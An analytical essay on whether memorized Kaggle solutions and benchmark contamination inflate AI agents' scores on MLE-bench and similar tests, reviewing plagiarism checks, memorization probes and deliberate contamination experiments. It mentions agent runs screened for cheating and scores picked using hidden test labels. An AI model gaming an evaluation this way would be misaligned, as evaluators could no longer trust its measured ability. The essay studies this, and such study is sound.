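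*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post by the benchmark's developers, announced that they would open a private test set built from other papers. Keeping the selection secret prevents agent developers from tuning their agents to it but doesn't prevent memorization, since the papers are public.

The post also describes how grading errors could affect any comparison of old and new papers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the team's own scaffold and 78% with Claude Code. Correcting the grading of eight tasks and removing one impossible task raised the Claude Code score to 95%. Many of the errors were found only when an agent was good enough to reach a valid answer that the graders hadn't expected. Old tasks have had years of such corrections, so an agent could score higher on them than on new tasks simply because their grading is better.

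*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does not rely on dates alone, though it tests the search for hypotheses rather than replication. It covers 1,386 papers from 2024 onward in 12 disciplines. In one task, a model receives a research question and picks three of 75 earlier papers as possible inspirations for the study. GPT-4o found 45.7% of the true inspirations, whereas random choice would find 4%. The researchers take this as a sign that models can make connections that scientists haven't yet noted, but a model trained on the finished paper might instead have memorized which works it cites.

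Liu and colleagues checked the models' performance on a stricter subset of papers, chosen to avoid contamination completely. Similar scores on the subset and the full set would be weak evidence against inflation, because the full set is also recent. GPT-4o's training data ends in October 2023 and included neither group, apart from early preprints, so its scores on the two should be similar even if memorization would help a great deal. A model with a mid-2024 cutoff could have been trained on some of the papers, but summaries and discussions of them had only a few months to spread.

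The overlap between the two sets hides part of any difference as well. If a share *s* of all papers belongs to the stricter subset, then

full set − subset = (1 − *s*) × (remaining papers − subset).

If half of the papers are in the subset and memory raises scores on the other half by 10 points, the average for all papers is only 5 points higher than the average for the subset. Comparing the subset with the remaining papers would show the full 10-point difference.

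The comparison mainly lacks papers that the models have certainly seen. These would be fairly easy to add because Liu and colleagues extract the research questions and inspirations automatically. Running the same procedure on papers from 2020 or 2021 would give an exposed group of over a thousand tasks, far more than the 18 older papers available for gpt-5 in FIRE-Bench. With that many tasks, chance would no longer be the main obstacle to interpreting the comparison, though tasks from different years would still differ in difficulty.

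## Looking for copied code and copied strategies in the agents' solutions

Besides using time splits to look for inflated scores, researchers can compare an agent's code with what people have published about the same competition. This comparison doesn't require unseen tasks of equal difficulty. It can reveal that an agent copied something, but not how much the copying raised its score.

### How Dolos compares code

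MLE-bench's plagiarism detector is Dolos, an open-source tool for catching students who copy each other's programs. As Maertens, Van Neyghem and colleagues (2024) explain in *Discovering and exploring cases of educational source code plagiarism with Dolos*, it parses each file into a syntax tree, masks the names, text strings and comments, and writes the tree out as a sequence of tokens. The tokens record only the type of each element, so renaming variables doesn't hide a copy. For example, `folds = GroupKFold(5)` and `cv = StratifiedKFold(10)` produce the same tokens, because each line calls a function with one whole number and assigns the result to a variable.

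Dolos then turns every run of 23 consecutive tokens into a number called a hash. These runs are short. *Measuring code similarity*, a blog post about the tool, gives an example in which a two-line function has 30 tokens. To save memory, Dolos keeps only the smallest hash in each window of 17 consecutive hashes, and the hashes it keeps are the file's fingerprints. Two files that share a passage of at least 39 tokens always share a fingerprint, because the passage contains a full window of 17 runs and Dolos picks the same hash from it in both files.

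The similarity of files *A* and *B* is

(*S*_A + *S*_B) / (*T*_A + *T*_B),

where *T* is the number of fingerprints in a file and *S* is the number of those that also occur in the other file. Identical files score 100%. Moving blocks of code around makes little difference, but changing the structure every line or two can remove all the shared fingerprints.

### The check on MLE-bench's medal winners

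Chan and colleagues used Dolos to compare every medal-winning submission with the top 50 notebooks for its competition. They plotted each winning submission's similarity to its closest notebook for GPT-4o and o1-preview in the AIDE scaffold, and none exceeded the 60% threshold. Judging by the medal rates and the number of runs, the plot covers about 440 submissions, so very few of these medals can have come from near-copies of a popular notebook.

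The 60% threshold is harder to defend because MLE-bench applies it to 75 very different competitions. Maertens and colleagues warn that the right threshold depends heavily on the files, including their length and how many different solutions a problem allows. Dolos's web app estimates a new threshold for each collection, assuming that all the files answer the same assignment.

Differences in length can also hide a copy. Suppose an agent's script has 40 fingerprints, all copied from a notebook with 400. The similarity is (40 + 40) / (40 + 400), or 18%, although the agent wrote nothing of its own. At a threshold of 60%, Dolos flags a fully copied script only if it has more than about 43% as many fingerprints as the notebook.

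### Containment and a human baseline

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé avoided this problem in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* by measuring containment, the share of the smaller file's tokens that also appear in the larger one. In the example above, containment is 100%. They applied this measure to their own coding agent, Malena. With one of its models, Malena wins medals in 62.5% of 30 MLE-bench competitions, so it is much stronger than the agents Chan and colleagues checked.

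The researchers collected 1,350 human solutions to the 30 competitions and compared each with every file in a set of Malena's code, a total of 924,750 pairs. Some overlap is normal because most machine learning scripts load data and train models in similar ways. To measure this, the researchers also compared human solutions with one another. They flagged a pair only if both its containment and the length of its longest matching passage exceeded the 95th percentile for human pairs. No pair met both conditions.

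As a second check, they used a language model to turn chunks of code into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are close together when the code is similar. One of their measures, Chamfer similarity, matches each chunk with the most similar chunk in the other file and averages the similarity scores in both directions.

| Measure | Files compared | Median | 90th percentile | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
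|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Human and human | 0.8% | 7.7% | 14.3% | 45.3% |
| Containment | Agent and human | 0.2% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| Chamfer similarity | Human and human | 0.634 | 0.741 | 0.778 | 0.882 |
| Chamfer similarity | Agent and human | 0.638 | 0.713 | 0.726 | 0.746 |

On the embedding measure, a typical Malena solution is about as similar to the human solutions as the human solutions are to each other. Some pairs of human solutions match very closely, but no agent–human pair does.

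The containment percentiles are less informative than they look, because they include pairs from different competitions, where nobody would expect copying. If the files were spread evenly over the 30 competitions, only about one pair in 30 would come from the same competition. Almost a third of those pairs could then lie above the 99th percentile without changing its value. The absence of flagged pairs is stronger evidence against copying, since it covers every pair.

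The human baseline may also be too lenient. Brilliantov and colleagues describe the human solutions as independently written, but 1% of the human pairs have a containment above 45%. Kaggle entrants often build on each other's public notebooks, which would explain the overlap. If so, copying among humans raised the threshold for flagging the agent.

Both checks would miss a short copied passage. If Malena copied a decisive five-line calculation from a notebook into a 400-line script, containment would rise by only about one percentage point, far too little to reach the 14.3% threshold. Chamfer similarity has much the same problem because it averages over all the chunks in a file. Copying one chunk out of 20 might raise that chunk's similarity from 0.64 to 1, but the file's average would rise by only 0.018.

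Brilliantov and colleagues also argue that a model that had memorized whole solutions should do nearly as well when it writes a script in a single response as when it can explore the data and run code. In their experiments, an agent that worked in a coding environment and made repeated attempts over six hours did significantly better than a single response. This is good evidence that the models don't simply reproduce finished solutions, but it doesn't rule out help from memory. A model that remembers the winning approach still has to write the code, fix errors and tune the training, and the coding environment would help with all of these.

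### A language model as the judge

Copied ideas are harder to detect than copied code, and Nam, Yoon and colleagues used a language model to look for them. Their agent, *MLE-STAR*, had produced three solutions for each competition using Gemini 2.0 Flash. They paired each of 25 top discussion posts from seven competitions with the three solutions for that competition, which gave 75 pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro then labelled the solution in each pair "Novel" or "Same", and it chose "Novel" for all 75.

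The 75 pairs contain only 21 different solutions. If these were independent and the judge made no mistakes, up to 13% of such solutions could be copies, at the 95% confidence level. But solutions by the same agent to the same competition are probably similar, and counting each competition as a single observation raises the limit to 35%.

The judge's reliability is a bigger concern. It is instructed to check whether the solution "just copy and pastes" the discussion, and to answer "Novel" if the solution is sufficiently different. A discussion post is mostly prose, so almost any working program differs from it. A solution could use the winner's model, features and validation method and still count as "Novel" under these instructions.

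Nam and colleagues report no test of whether the judge can recognize a derived solution. They could have asked a programmer to implement some of the posts, then mixed those programs with solutions by people who had never read the posts. If the judge caught only half of the derived solutions, the 13% limit would rise to 27%. Language models can also raise false alarms, as MLE-bench's log checker did. The wording of the question and the consequences of a wrong answer both matter, so a judge needs to be tested on examples with known answers.

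The check also left out the solutions MLE-STAR produced with Gemini 2.5 Pro. With that model, MLE-STAR won medals in 64% of the 22 competitions it attempted, compared with 44% with Gemini 2.0 Flash. A stronger model may remember more and may be better at turning a remembered idea into working code. MLE-STAR also searches the web for suitable models, so even a "Same" verdict would not have shown that the idea came from memory.

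### Signs that models do hold memorized material

GPT-4's base model could continue the Titanic data file, so the lack of copied solutions doesn't mean that the models have memorized nothing from Kaggle. Bordt and colleagues tested this kind of recall by showing a model consecutive rows from a random place in a file and asking for the next row word for word. They report that GPT-4 got 222 of 250 Titanic rows exactly right and GPT-3.5 got 194. Neither model got any rows right on Spaceship Titanic, a newer Kaggle dataset.

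They also hid each passenger's name and asked the models to fill it in from the rest of the row. GPT-4 got 236 of 250 names right on Titanic but only 2 of 250 on Spaceship Titanic. A general ability to continue tables would have helped on both datasets, so the models were recalling specific data. The result shows that a model can memorize Kaggle data exactly, but not that models have memorized the data or code for MLE-bench's competitions, which use less famous datasets.

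A second sign is that Google's service repeatedly blocked Gemini 1.5 Pro's outputs for "recitation" when Chan and colleagues tried to evaluate it on MLE-bench, so they gave up and left it out of their original results. According to Google Cloud's technical documentation page *vertexai.preview.generative models.FinishReason*, this label means the system stopped the response because of "unauthorized citations". The model may have been reproducing Kaggle notebooks.

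The flags are weak evidence for that, though. In *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reports that long strings of repeated syllables, such as "na na na", seemed to trigger the flag during audio transcription. According to another comment, resending the same prompt may produce a response. Standard code for loading data or training a model might also trigger the filter, since it appears all over the web. Chan and colleagues don't report which passages the filter blocked.

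The blocked outputs leave a gap in the plagiarism check, because Gemini 1.5 Pro may have been the model most likely to recite public code, and it produced no results for Dolos to examine. A similar filter could also affect checks on other Gemini agents, including MLE-STAR, by blocking close copies before they become part of a solution. In that case, a lack of copied code would be partly due to the filter rather than the model's own behaviour.

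### The same strategy in different code

The code comparisons make it unlikely that the agents tested won many medals by reciting whole notebooks. Recitation is the crudest form of score inflation, and it would make a medal nearly worthless as a sign of engineering skill. But the comparisons provide little evidence about remembered strategies, partly because Dolos discards much of the information that would reveal them. It ignores the names of pretrained models and data columns, and it treats different settings of the same kind as identical. In the earlier example, `GroupKFold` keeps related rows together when it splits the data for validation and `StratifiedKFold` does not. The choice between them could decide a competition, but Dolos produces the same fingerprints for both lines.

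Malena's own runs show that two programs can share a strategy without sharing code. In a competition on grading eye disease from photographs, Malena used a form of pseudo-labelling with both GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3, which means training a model, using it to predict labels for the unlabelled test images, and then training again with those predictions included. The GLM 5.2 version gave the predicted labels a weight of 0.2, repeated the process over several rounds, and searched up to 324 combinations of the resulting models. The Kimi K3 version was much simpler. None of the runs by AiScientist or MLEvolve, two other agents tested on this competition, used the technique.

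Brilliantov and colleagues call this independent rediscovery, since neither run had access to the other. But both models could have learned the idea from the same Kaggle posts, and the paper describes pseudo-labelling as a technique borrowed from the Kaggle community. It is also a general method that a skilled engineer might try in many competitions, so its use here doesn't prove that either model remembered this one, and comparing the code can't settle whether they did.

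The method used to find this match could be a better test. Brilliantov and colleagues had a language model read the code and describe each technique without mentioning the specific task, then grouped similar descriptions. Researchers could describe the winners' posts the same way and count how often an agent uses the unusual technique that won a particular competition.

A high count alone would not show memorization, because the technique may suit the data. Repeating the count with a model trained before the competitions took place would show how often skill alone leads a model to the winning technique. If the older model used that technique in 2 of 10 competitions and a newer model of similar ability used it in 7, memorization would be a plausible reason for the difference, even if none of the newer model's code matched a public notebook.

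## How much a remembered solution can help an agent

An agent that remembers how someone won a competition still has to write the code, get it to run and finish in time. If agents mostly fail at those steps, memory may add little to their scores, which would explain why the tests so far have found so little inflation. Chan and colleagues' results allow a partial check of this idea. Other teams have given agents the relevant knowledge directly or deliberately contaminated models.

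### Getting a solution to run

In MLE-bench's main experiment, GPT-4o in the AIDE scaffold produced a valid submission in 54.9% of its attempts. It submitted nothing in 29.3% and an unusable file in the other 15.8%, even though it could check the file's format without limit. Agents also ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, and rarely considered how long their code would take to run.

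| Model | Scaffold | Valid submissions | Medal rate | Medals per valid submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MLAB | 44.3% | 0.8% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o | OpenHands | 52.0% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o | AIDE | 54.9% | 8.7% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | AIDE | 27.3% | 3.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AIDE | 51.1% | 7.6% | 14.9% |
| o1-preview | AIDE | 82.8% | 16.9% | 20.4% |

The three GPT-4o agents use the same model, so they have the same memory of Kaggle. That memory can have added at most 0.8 percentage points to the medal rate of MLAB, the scaffold from MLAgentBench, because its whole medal rate was 0.8%. Invalid files explain only a little of the difference between the scaffolds. MLAB and OpenHands often ended their runs early, sometimes within minutes, whereas AIDE keeps prompting the model to improve its solution until the time runs out. Even a model that has memorized the winning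 method may need many attempts to make it work.

In AIDE, o1-preview outperforms GPT-4o mostly because it produces valid submissions more often. Its medal rate is 1.94 times GPT-4o's, its share of valid submissions is 1.51 times as high, and its number of medals per valid submission is 1.29 times as high.

o1-preview won a medal in 16.9% of competitions with one attempt and 34.1% with eight. If it could reliably recall and implement winning solutions, it would win medals in the same competitions every time, and extra attempts would add little. The doubling suggests that success depended heavily on chance during execution, although recall may also vary between attempts.

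A rough formula shows how failed runs could hide the effect of memory. Let *r* be the share of competitions whose solution the model remembers, *v* the share of attempts that produce a valid submission, and *f* the share of valid submissions in remembered competitions that win a medal only because of memory. Then

inflation = *r* × *v* × *f*.

If GPT-4o remembers half of the solutions and memory determines the outcome of one in 20 of its valid submissions in those competitions, the inflation is 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.05, or 1.4 points. The experiment with disguised descriptions would usually fail to detect an effect of that size. With 97% valid submissions, about the rate that *The FM Agent* reports, the same amount of memorization would add 2.4 points. But *f* might fall as agents improve, because a stronger agent is more likely to find the winning method without remembering it.

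### Labels, limits and common practice

Remembered labels are a poor way to win a medal because MLE-bench requires predictions to come from a separately trained model. Even without that rule, a few labels would barely change the score. If a trained model is 90% accurate on 3,000 test items and the agent remembers 30 of the answers, filling them in would correct about three mistakes and raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Remembered labels therefore might not inflate medal rates, but this argument doesn't apply to remembered strategies, which the rule allows.

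A remembered strategy may need more compute than the agent has. For example, if a winner trained each of five large networks on five splits of the data, at three hours per run, reproducing the solution would take 75 hours on one GPU, and MLE-bench allows 24. An agent that starts anyway may run out of time and do worse than one that never knew the method.

Chan and colleagues varied both the time and hardware limits. When they allowed 100 hours per competition and ten times as many drafts, GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. With a second GPU it was 10.2%, but that gain of 1.5 points is smaller than the standard error of 2.0 points. They read several logs from the second-GPU runs and found no attempt to use the extra GPU, so the result doesn't show whether hardware was limiting the agent. The gain from extra time could come from remembered methods that take a long time to train or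 from ordinary trial and error. Repeating the 100-hour runs with disguised competition descriptions would help distinguish these explanations.

CoMind, the agent that reads other entrants' posts and code, is a clearer case of an ambitious approach hurting an agent's results. In two competitions that involved turning one text into another, it tried to fine-tune large language models, but the runs often exceeded a one-hour limit. It beat 41% of human entrants in those competitions, while a simpler agent with access to similar material beat 55%.

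The winning method may also have become common practice. An approach that won an image competition in 2016 may now be taught in introductory courses, so a model would try it without remembering the contest. Disguising the competition would then not change the model's score, and the medal would reflect a skill that carries over to new tasks. This explanation fits Chan and colleagues' observation that agents score well where "well-known approaches" are enough, and GPT-4o did win most of its medals in the low-complexity competitions. It is less plausible for competitions decided by an odd feature of the data, since no general course would teach that feature.

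Stronger agents with better execution would overcome the first obstacle, and larger time budgets would make slow methods more practical. Neither change would make agents rely more on memory for standard techniques.

### Giving agents the knowledge directly

Three teams compared agents with and without access to Kaggle material. All of them report the percentage of human entrants that the agent beat:

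| Agent | Material supplied | Competitions | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KompeteAI | Notebooks and research papers | 15 older | 45.1% | 47.6% |
| KompeteAI | Notebooks and research papers | 11 recent | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| AutoMind | Expert posts and research papers | 15 from MLE-bench | 33% | 41% |
| AIDE | One popular notebook per draft | 20 from MLE-bench | 51.2% | 46.9% |
| AIDE | Retrieved posts and notebooks | 20 from MLE-bench | 51.2% | 51.0% |

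Kulibaba and colleagues conclude that outside ideas matter more in recent competitions, because removing retrieval lowered KompeteAI's score by 17% on those and by 5% on older ones. In absolute terms the losses are almost equal, at 2.4 and 2.5 points. With 11 competitions, a loss of 2.4 points could come from a single competition in which the agent beat 26% of entrants with retrieval and none without it. Other parts of the agent mattered more. Without the step that merges promising solutions, KompeteAI beat 38.5% of entrants in the older competitions and 9.5% in the recent ones.

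AutoMind gained more from its knowledge base, which holds 3,237 forum posts about 455 Kaggle competitions as well as recent research papers. Luo and colleagues tested AutoMind with DeepSeek-V3, running it three times per competition. The knowledge base added 11 points on easy tasks, 12 on medium ones and 2 on hard ones. On the medium tasks it also raised the share of working solutions by 5.6 points, so part of the benefit came from more reliable code. A model that remembers working code might benefit in the same way, which would raise *v* in the formula above as well as *f*.

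The BELKA competition asks which small molecules bind to certain proteins. With its knowledge base, AutoMind found two papers on predicting how drugs bind to their targets and built a network inspired by them. Without it, the agent computed summary statistics for each molecule and trained a simple network on those. AutoMind's average precision, the competition's metric, was 0.39 with the knowledge base and 0.19 without.

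The AIDE results come from Li and colleagues, who gave the agent material about the very competition it was attempting, limited to what entrants had published before the deadline. On average this did not help, but the average conceals large differences:

| Type of task | Competitions | AIDE alone | With a notebook | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 8 | 52.5% | 45.9% | 43.4% |
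| Tables | 4 | 48.3% | 67.3% | 68.8% |
| Text classification | 3 | 61.0% | 15.7% | 33.8% |
| Text to text | 2 | 22.8% | 50.3% | 55.0% |
| Audio classification | 1 | 27.1% | 27.2% | 25.9% |
| Image to image | 1 | 56.8% | 93.2% | 61.7% |
| Image regression | 1 | 99.2% | 34.2% | 99.2% |

In the image regression competition, the notebook version fell from 99.2% to 34.2%. That result accounts for 3.3 of the 4.3 points lost overall with the notebooks. An invalid submission counts as zero, so some of the large drops may come from failed runs.

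The averages are also imprecise. If every competition changed by the average for its type, the estimated effect of retrieval would have a standard error of about 4 points and a 95% interval of roughly −8 to 8. Differences between competitions of the same type would widen the interval. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that retrieval adds as much as AutoMind's knowledge base did.

CoMind itself beat 66.8% of humans on these 20 competitions using the same language model. When Li and colleagues removed its access to community material, its share of valid submissions and its other scores fell significantly. CoMind analyses the material, proposes ideas and has several coding agents try them in parallel, whereas the AIDE versions mostly add text to the prompt. The same information can apparently help a lot or not at all, depending on how the scaffold uses it.

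### When these gains limit the effect of memory

It is tempting to reason that if supplying knowledge adds 2.5 points, remembering it can't add more than that. The argument fails if the model already remembers the solution. Let *S*(0) be the agent's score with no knowledge of how people solved a competition, *S*(*M*) its score with what the model remembers, and *S*(*M* + *K*) its score with both memory and supplied material. Inflation and the measured gain are then different quantities:

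inflation = *S*(*M*) − *S*(0)

measured gain = *S*(*M* + *K*) − *S*(*M*).

Suppose the agent would score 30% with no knowledge of the solution, 45% with what it remembers, and 50% when given the full solution. The experiment would show a gain of 5 points, although memory had inflated the score by 15. The gain from supplying the solution shrinks as the model remembers it better.

The score gain from supplied material is an upper limit on inflation from memorization if three conditions hold. The model must not have seen the competition in training, the material must contain at least as much as a model could remember, and the agent must use the material at least as well as it would use its own memory. None of the three experiments meets all three conditions.

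KompeteAI and AutoMind were barred from retrieving solutions to the competition they were attempting, so their gains reflect lessons from other contests and count as general skill, not score inflation. A specific trick that won the target competition could help an agent much more than these lessons, or not at all if the agent couldn't implement it.

Li and colleagues did supply material about the target competition, but winners usually publish their accounts after the deadline. The 20 competitions also date from 2022 or earlier, so o4-mini, the model used by every agent in that comparison, had probably seen many of them in training. The losses in text classification suggest that the third condition is not met either, since a notebook in the prompt can keep an agent from using a simpler approach that works.

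Supplied knowledge can also help an agent more than the same knowledge in memory. The two papers that AutoMind used for BELKA date from 2018 and 2021, so DeepSeek-V3's training data very likely covered both methods. The model used them only when the knowledge base supplied them. Contamination may often have little effect because the model doesn't recall the useful idea from training when solving the task.

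A more informative experiment would use competitions that ended after the model's cutoff and give the agent the winner's write-up in half of its runs. If the write-up added 5 points, remembering similar write-ups probably wouldn't add much more than that in comparable older competitions. The experiment would need a scaffold that handles long prompts well, because a gain of zero from AIDE might only show that AIDE handles them badly.

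### Contaminating models on purpose

Researchers can control exposure completely if they train the model themselves. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) continued the pretraining of four small open models (0.5 to 4 billion parameters) on 25 billion tokens. For one version of each model, they mixed five copies of two test sets, GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MBPP (short Python exercises), into the first 2 billion tokens.

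The contaminated models' scores jumped when the test items appeared in their training data, then fell back as training continued on clean text. By the end they had no consistent advantage over the clean versions. Kocyigit and Yildirim then trained both versions further on each benchmark's separate training set, which contained no test items. After this, the contaminated models again scored 2 to 4 points higher in almost every case. They had apparently kept some of the information, and training on similar problems made it useful again.

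The gaps are small compared with their margins of error. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so at 60% accuracy the researchers' formula gives a 95% interval of about ±3.7 points for the difference between two models. The formula treats the two scores as independent, which probably overstates the error because both models answer the same questions. It also leaves out variation between training runs. The pattern across models is more convincing than the result for any single model.

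Only part of the gap was inflation. When the later training used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, the contaminated models also gained an advantage on related benchmarks they had not seen. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, they had an advantage only on the contaminated benchmarks.

Fine-tuning directly on test questions has a larger effect. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the questions from six mathematics and science benchmarks, together with step-by-step answers from a stronger model. It averaged 47.2% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for a version fine-tuned only on clean data.

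Reinforcement learning on clean data did not remove this advantage. After both models had this training, the contaminated one scored 45.5% and the clean one 40.5%, a gap of 5.0 points. The researchers report a gap of 7.1 points because they compare the contaminated model with a clean version that had no reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned four models that were already good at reasoning, and their average scores rose by 2.7 to 11.8 points. These gains are relative to each model's score before fine-tuning, so they include the effect of anything it learned that would also help on new questions.

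Test questions may also enter the training data in other words, which ordinary filters for exact copies miss. Spiesberger and colleagues searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model, and found at least one item with equivalent content for every MBPP exercise and for 77.5% of the problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. They then fine-tuned the model on copies of half of a benchmark and tested it on both halves. MuSR consists of murder mysteries and ZebraLogic of logic puzzles:

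| Benchmark | Copies in training | Before training | Items with a copy | Items without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 0.6 |
| MuSR | Reworded | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | −0.4 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 5.0 |
| ZebraLogic | Reworded | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 3.0 |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 14.2 |
| MBPP | Reworded | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 1.5 |

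The last column comes closest to measuring score inflation, because the items without a copy serve as equally hard new tasks. On MuSR, the score rose by more than 20 points with almost no inflation by this measure. The model had learned how to solve that type of mystery, perhaps from the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the training examples. When trained on exact copies of MBPP exercises, the model mostly learned those particular exercises. The MBPP figures are noisy, however, since the untrained model's scores on the two halves already differed by about 6 points.

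In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues replaced 5% of a 10,000-example fine-tuning set with reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 originals. Olmo 3 then scored 66.4% on those originals and 54.4% on the other 125, compared with 50.0% overall for a version trained only on clean data. The 16-point advantage on the originals has a 95% interval of roughly 6 to 27 points. The 4-point advantage on the others could easily be due to chance, and it did not appear when the team repeated the test with Qwen3.

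The dose was realistic for short Python exercises but would be far too high for a Kaggle competition. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated a rate of 4 in 10,000 training items for those exercises. At that rate, a collection of a billion documents would include 400,000 reworded accounts of each competition. The archive that Li and colleagues assembled for CoMind has 28,684 posts and notebooks for all 75 MLE-bench competitions, or about 380 per competition. The web holds further copies and later write-ups, but it is unlikely to hold a thousand times as many.

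All of these experiments used questions or short coding exercises, where a remembered answer can be the whole response. An MLE-bench attempt is much longer. For each competition, o1-preview generated about 200,000 tokens and read 1.7 million, and most of that work went into code that no single remembered answer could supply. The gains of 2 to 16 points therefore can't be used as estimates for Kaggle agents.

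Long attempts might make memory more useful, because an agent can test a vague recollection and keep it if the validation score improves. If a model has a 1% chance of recalling the winning trick each time it drafts a solution, the chance that the trick appears at least once in 100 independent drafts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. AIDE allows up to 500 drafts in a day.

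## Exposure that comes after pretraining

Chan and colleagues tested GPT-4o agents with medal rates below 9% for score inflation. They checked whether familiarity correlated with scores, and they rewrote the task descriptions. They did not guarantee that the results would hold for later models. Agents now win medals in most MLE-bench competitions, and they can also benefit from exposure to the tasks after pretraining. Developers may train a model on Kaggle competitions by reinforcement learning, or adjust a scaffold while watching its scores on the test tasks. An agent may also find a solution online during the run.

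### Medal rates in 2026

In *From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages*, Li, Murtadha and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and their own system, Praxist, on all 75 competitions. In Praxist, groups of 12 agents work on a competition and pass their findings to the next group. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* gives results for Malena, a single long coding session, on a subset of 14 competitions.

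| Agent and model | Competitions | Hardware and time | Submission that counts | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praxist, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 75 | Up to eight one-GPU jobs at once on H100s; 24 hours (36 for five tasks) | Best test score among attempts that passed an integrity check | 80.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 75 | Same | One accepted score per task after a screen for cheating | 73.3% |
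| Malena, GLM 5.2 | 14 | One A100, 24 hours | Best validation score | 55.7% |
| Malena, GLM 5.2 | 14 | One A100, 24 hours | Best test score | 60.4% |

Picking the attempt with the best test score uses the hidden labels, and doing so raised Malena's medal rate by 4.7 points. For three Malena agents that worked in parallel and exchanged messages, this selection raised the rate by almost 20 points, from 33.3% to 53.0%. Praxist's 80.0% includes the same kind of advantage, though its size is unknown. The advantage is unrelated to memorization, but it makes the figure hard to compare with GPT-4o's 8.7%. The 75-task results also come from a single run per agent.

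These agents have largely overcome the problem that held GPT-4o back, since Praxist got a score in all 75 competitions. A stronger agent can make more use of a remembered approach because it executes better, but it also has less need for one.

In a simple model, an agent needs the winning approach to earn a medal. It can implement that approach with probability *q*, and would discover it without memory with probability *s*. Its medal rate is *q* if it remembers every winning approach and *q* × *s* if it remembers none, so memory adds *q* × (1 − *s*). With invented numbers:

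| Agent | *q* | *s* | Medal rate without memory | Medal rate with memory | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 5% | 0.5% | 10% | 9.5 points |
| Intermediate | 70% | 30% | 21% | 70% | 49 points |
| Very strong | 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 95% | 9.5 points |

These figures exaggerate the effect because real agents don't remember every solution, but they show that inflation could grow and then shrink as agents improve. A medal rate of 80% isn't enough to tell where an agent is in this progression, because the same rate could come from good memory or from good ideas.

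Small improvements can also decide medals when an agent's score is close to the cut-offs. In the essay-scoring competition, Claude Code scored 0.8312 and earned no medal, while Praxist scored 0.8384 and earned gold, so a remembered trick that added about 0.007 would have been enough to move from no medal to gold.

*DSGym* (Nie, Wang et al., 2026) tested leading models on a set of recent Kaggle competitions. On the hard part of the set, more than 60% of submissions were valid but almost none earned a medal. The paper's explanation is that agents often stop once they have a solution that runs, without improving it much. The result is also consistent with agents lacking remembered strategies for new competitions. However, the tasks were selected for difficulty and the scaffold was simple, so comparing these results with MLE-bench does not measure score inflation.

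### Reinforcement learning on Kaggle competitions

Qiang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) built *MLE-Dojo*, a reinforcement learning environment made from more than 200 Kaggle competitions, including 68 of the 75 in MLE-bench. An agent submits code, sees its score and tries again. The reward is the share of human entrants the agent beats, averaged over Kaggle's public and private leaderboards.

MLE-Dojo shares 68 competitions with MLE-bench. It assigns 150 competitions to training and 50 to evaluation, so even if all 50 evaluation competitions came from MLE-bench, about 18 of the shared ones would be in the training set. A developer who trained a model on the full training set and then reported its MLE-bench medal rate would be testing it partly on competitions it had seen in training.

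Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026) used a smaller split to train two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They took the 20 competitions with the smallest datasets from each of three categories (tables, text and images), and put the 15 smallest in the training set and the other five in the test set. One test competition wouldn't run in their environment, which left 45 for training and 14 for testing. They checked that no competition was in both sets. They also disclosed that one test task belongs to the same Jigsaw series as a training task, but has different data and a different metric.

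Standard reinforcement learning raised the average share of humans the larger model beat in the test competitions from 9.6% to 18.8%. The paper's method, which replaces most of the code execution with another model's predictions of the outcome, raised it to 21.6%. The model had not practiced on the test competitions, so such practice can't explain these gains.

The split doesn't remove exposure from pretraining, however. Yang and colleagues cite contamination as one reason for not using MLE-bench directly, but MLE-Dojo contains most of the same competitions. Judging by the names, 18 of their 45 training competitions and five of their 14 test competitions are also in MLE-bench. Reinforcement learning might even make earlier memorization more useful. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiments, contaminated models regained an advantage on the test questions after training on similar problems.

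Overlap between training and test competitions could inflate scores more directly. In the method that Yang and colleagues used, a model makes *n* attempts at a competition, and each attempt's reward *r*ᵢ is compared with the group's average:

*A*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − (*r*₁ + … + *r*ₙ)/*n*.

Training makes the code in attempt *i* more likely if *A*ᵢ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose seven of eight attempts beat 50% of humans, and the eighth exploits an odd feature of the data and beats 90%. The average is 55%, so the eighth attempt gets a 35-point advantage and the others get −5. After enough repetitions, the model may use that feature whenever it recognizes the competition. It would have learned working code, whereas a model that has only read a winner's write-up still has to implement the idea.

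The 18 shared training competitions make up 24% of MLE-bench. If practice raised the medal rate on those by 25 points more than on comparable competitions without practice, the overall MLE-bench rate would be inflated by 0.24 × 25, or 6 points. Nobody appears to have measured the real effect. It could be estimated as

(after − before, practised competitions) − (after − before, held-out competitions).

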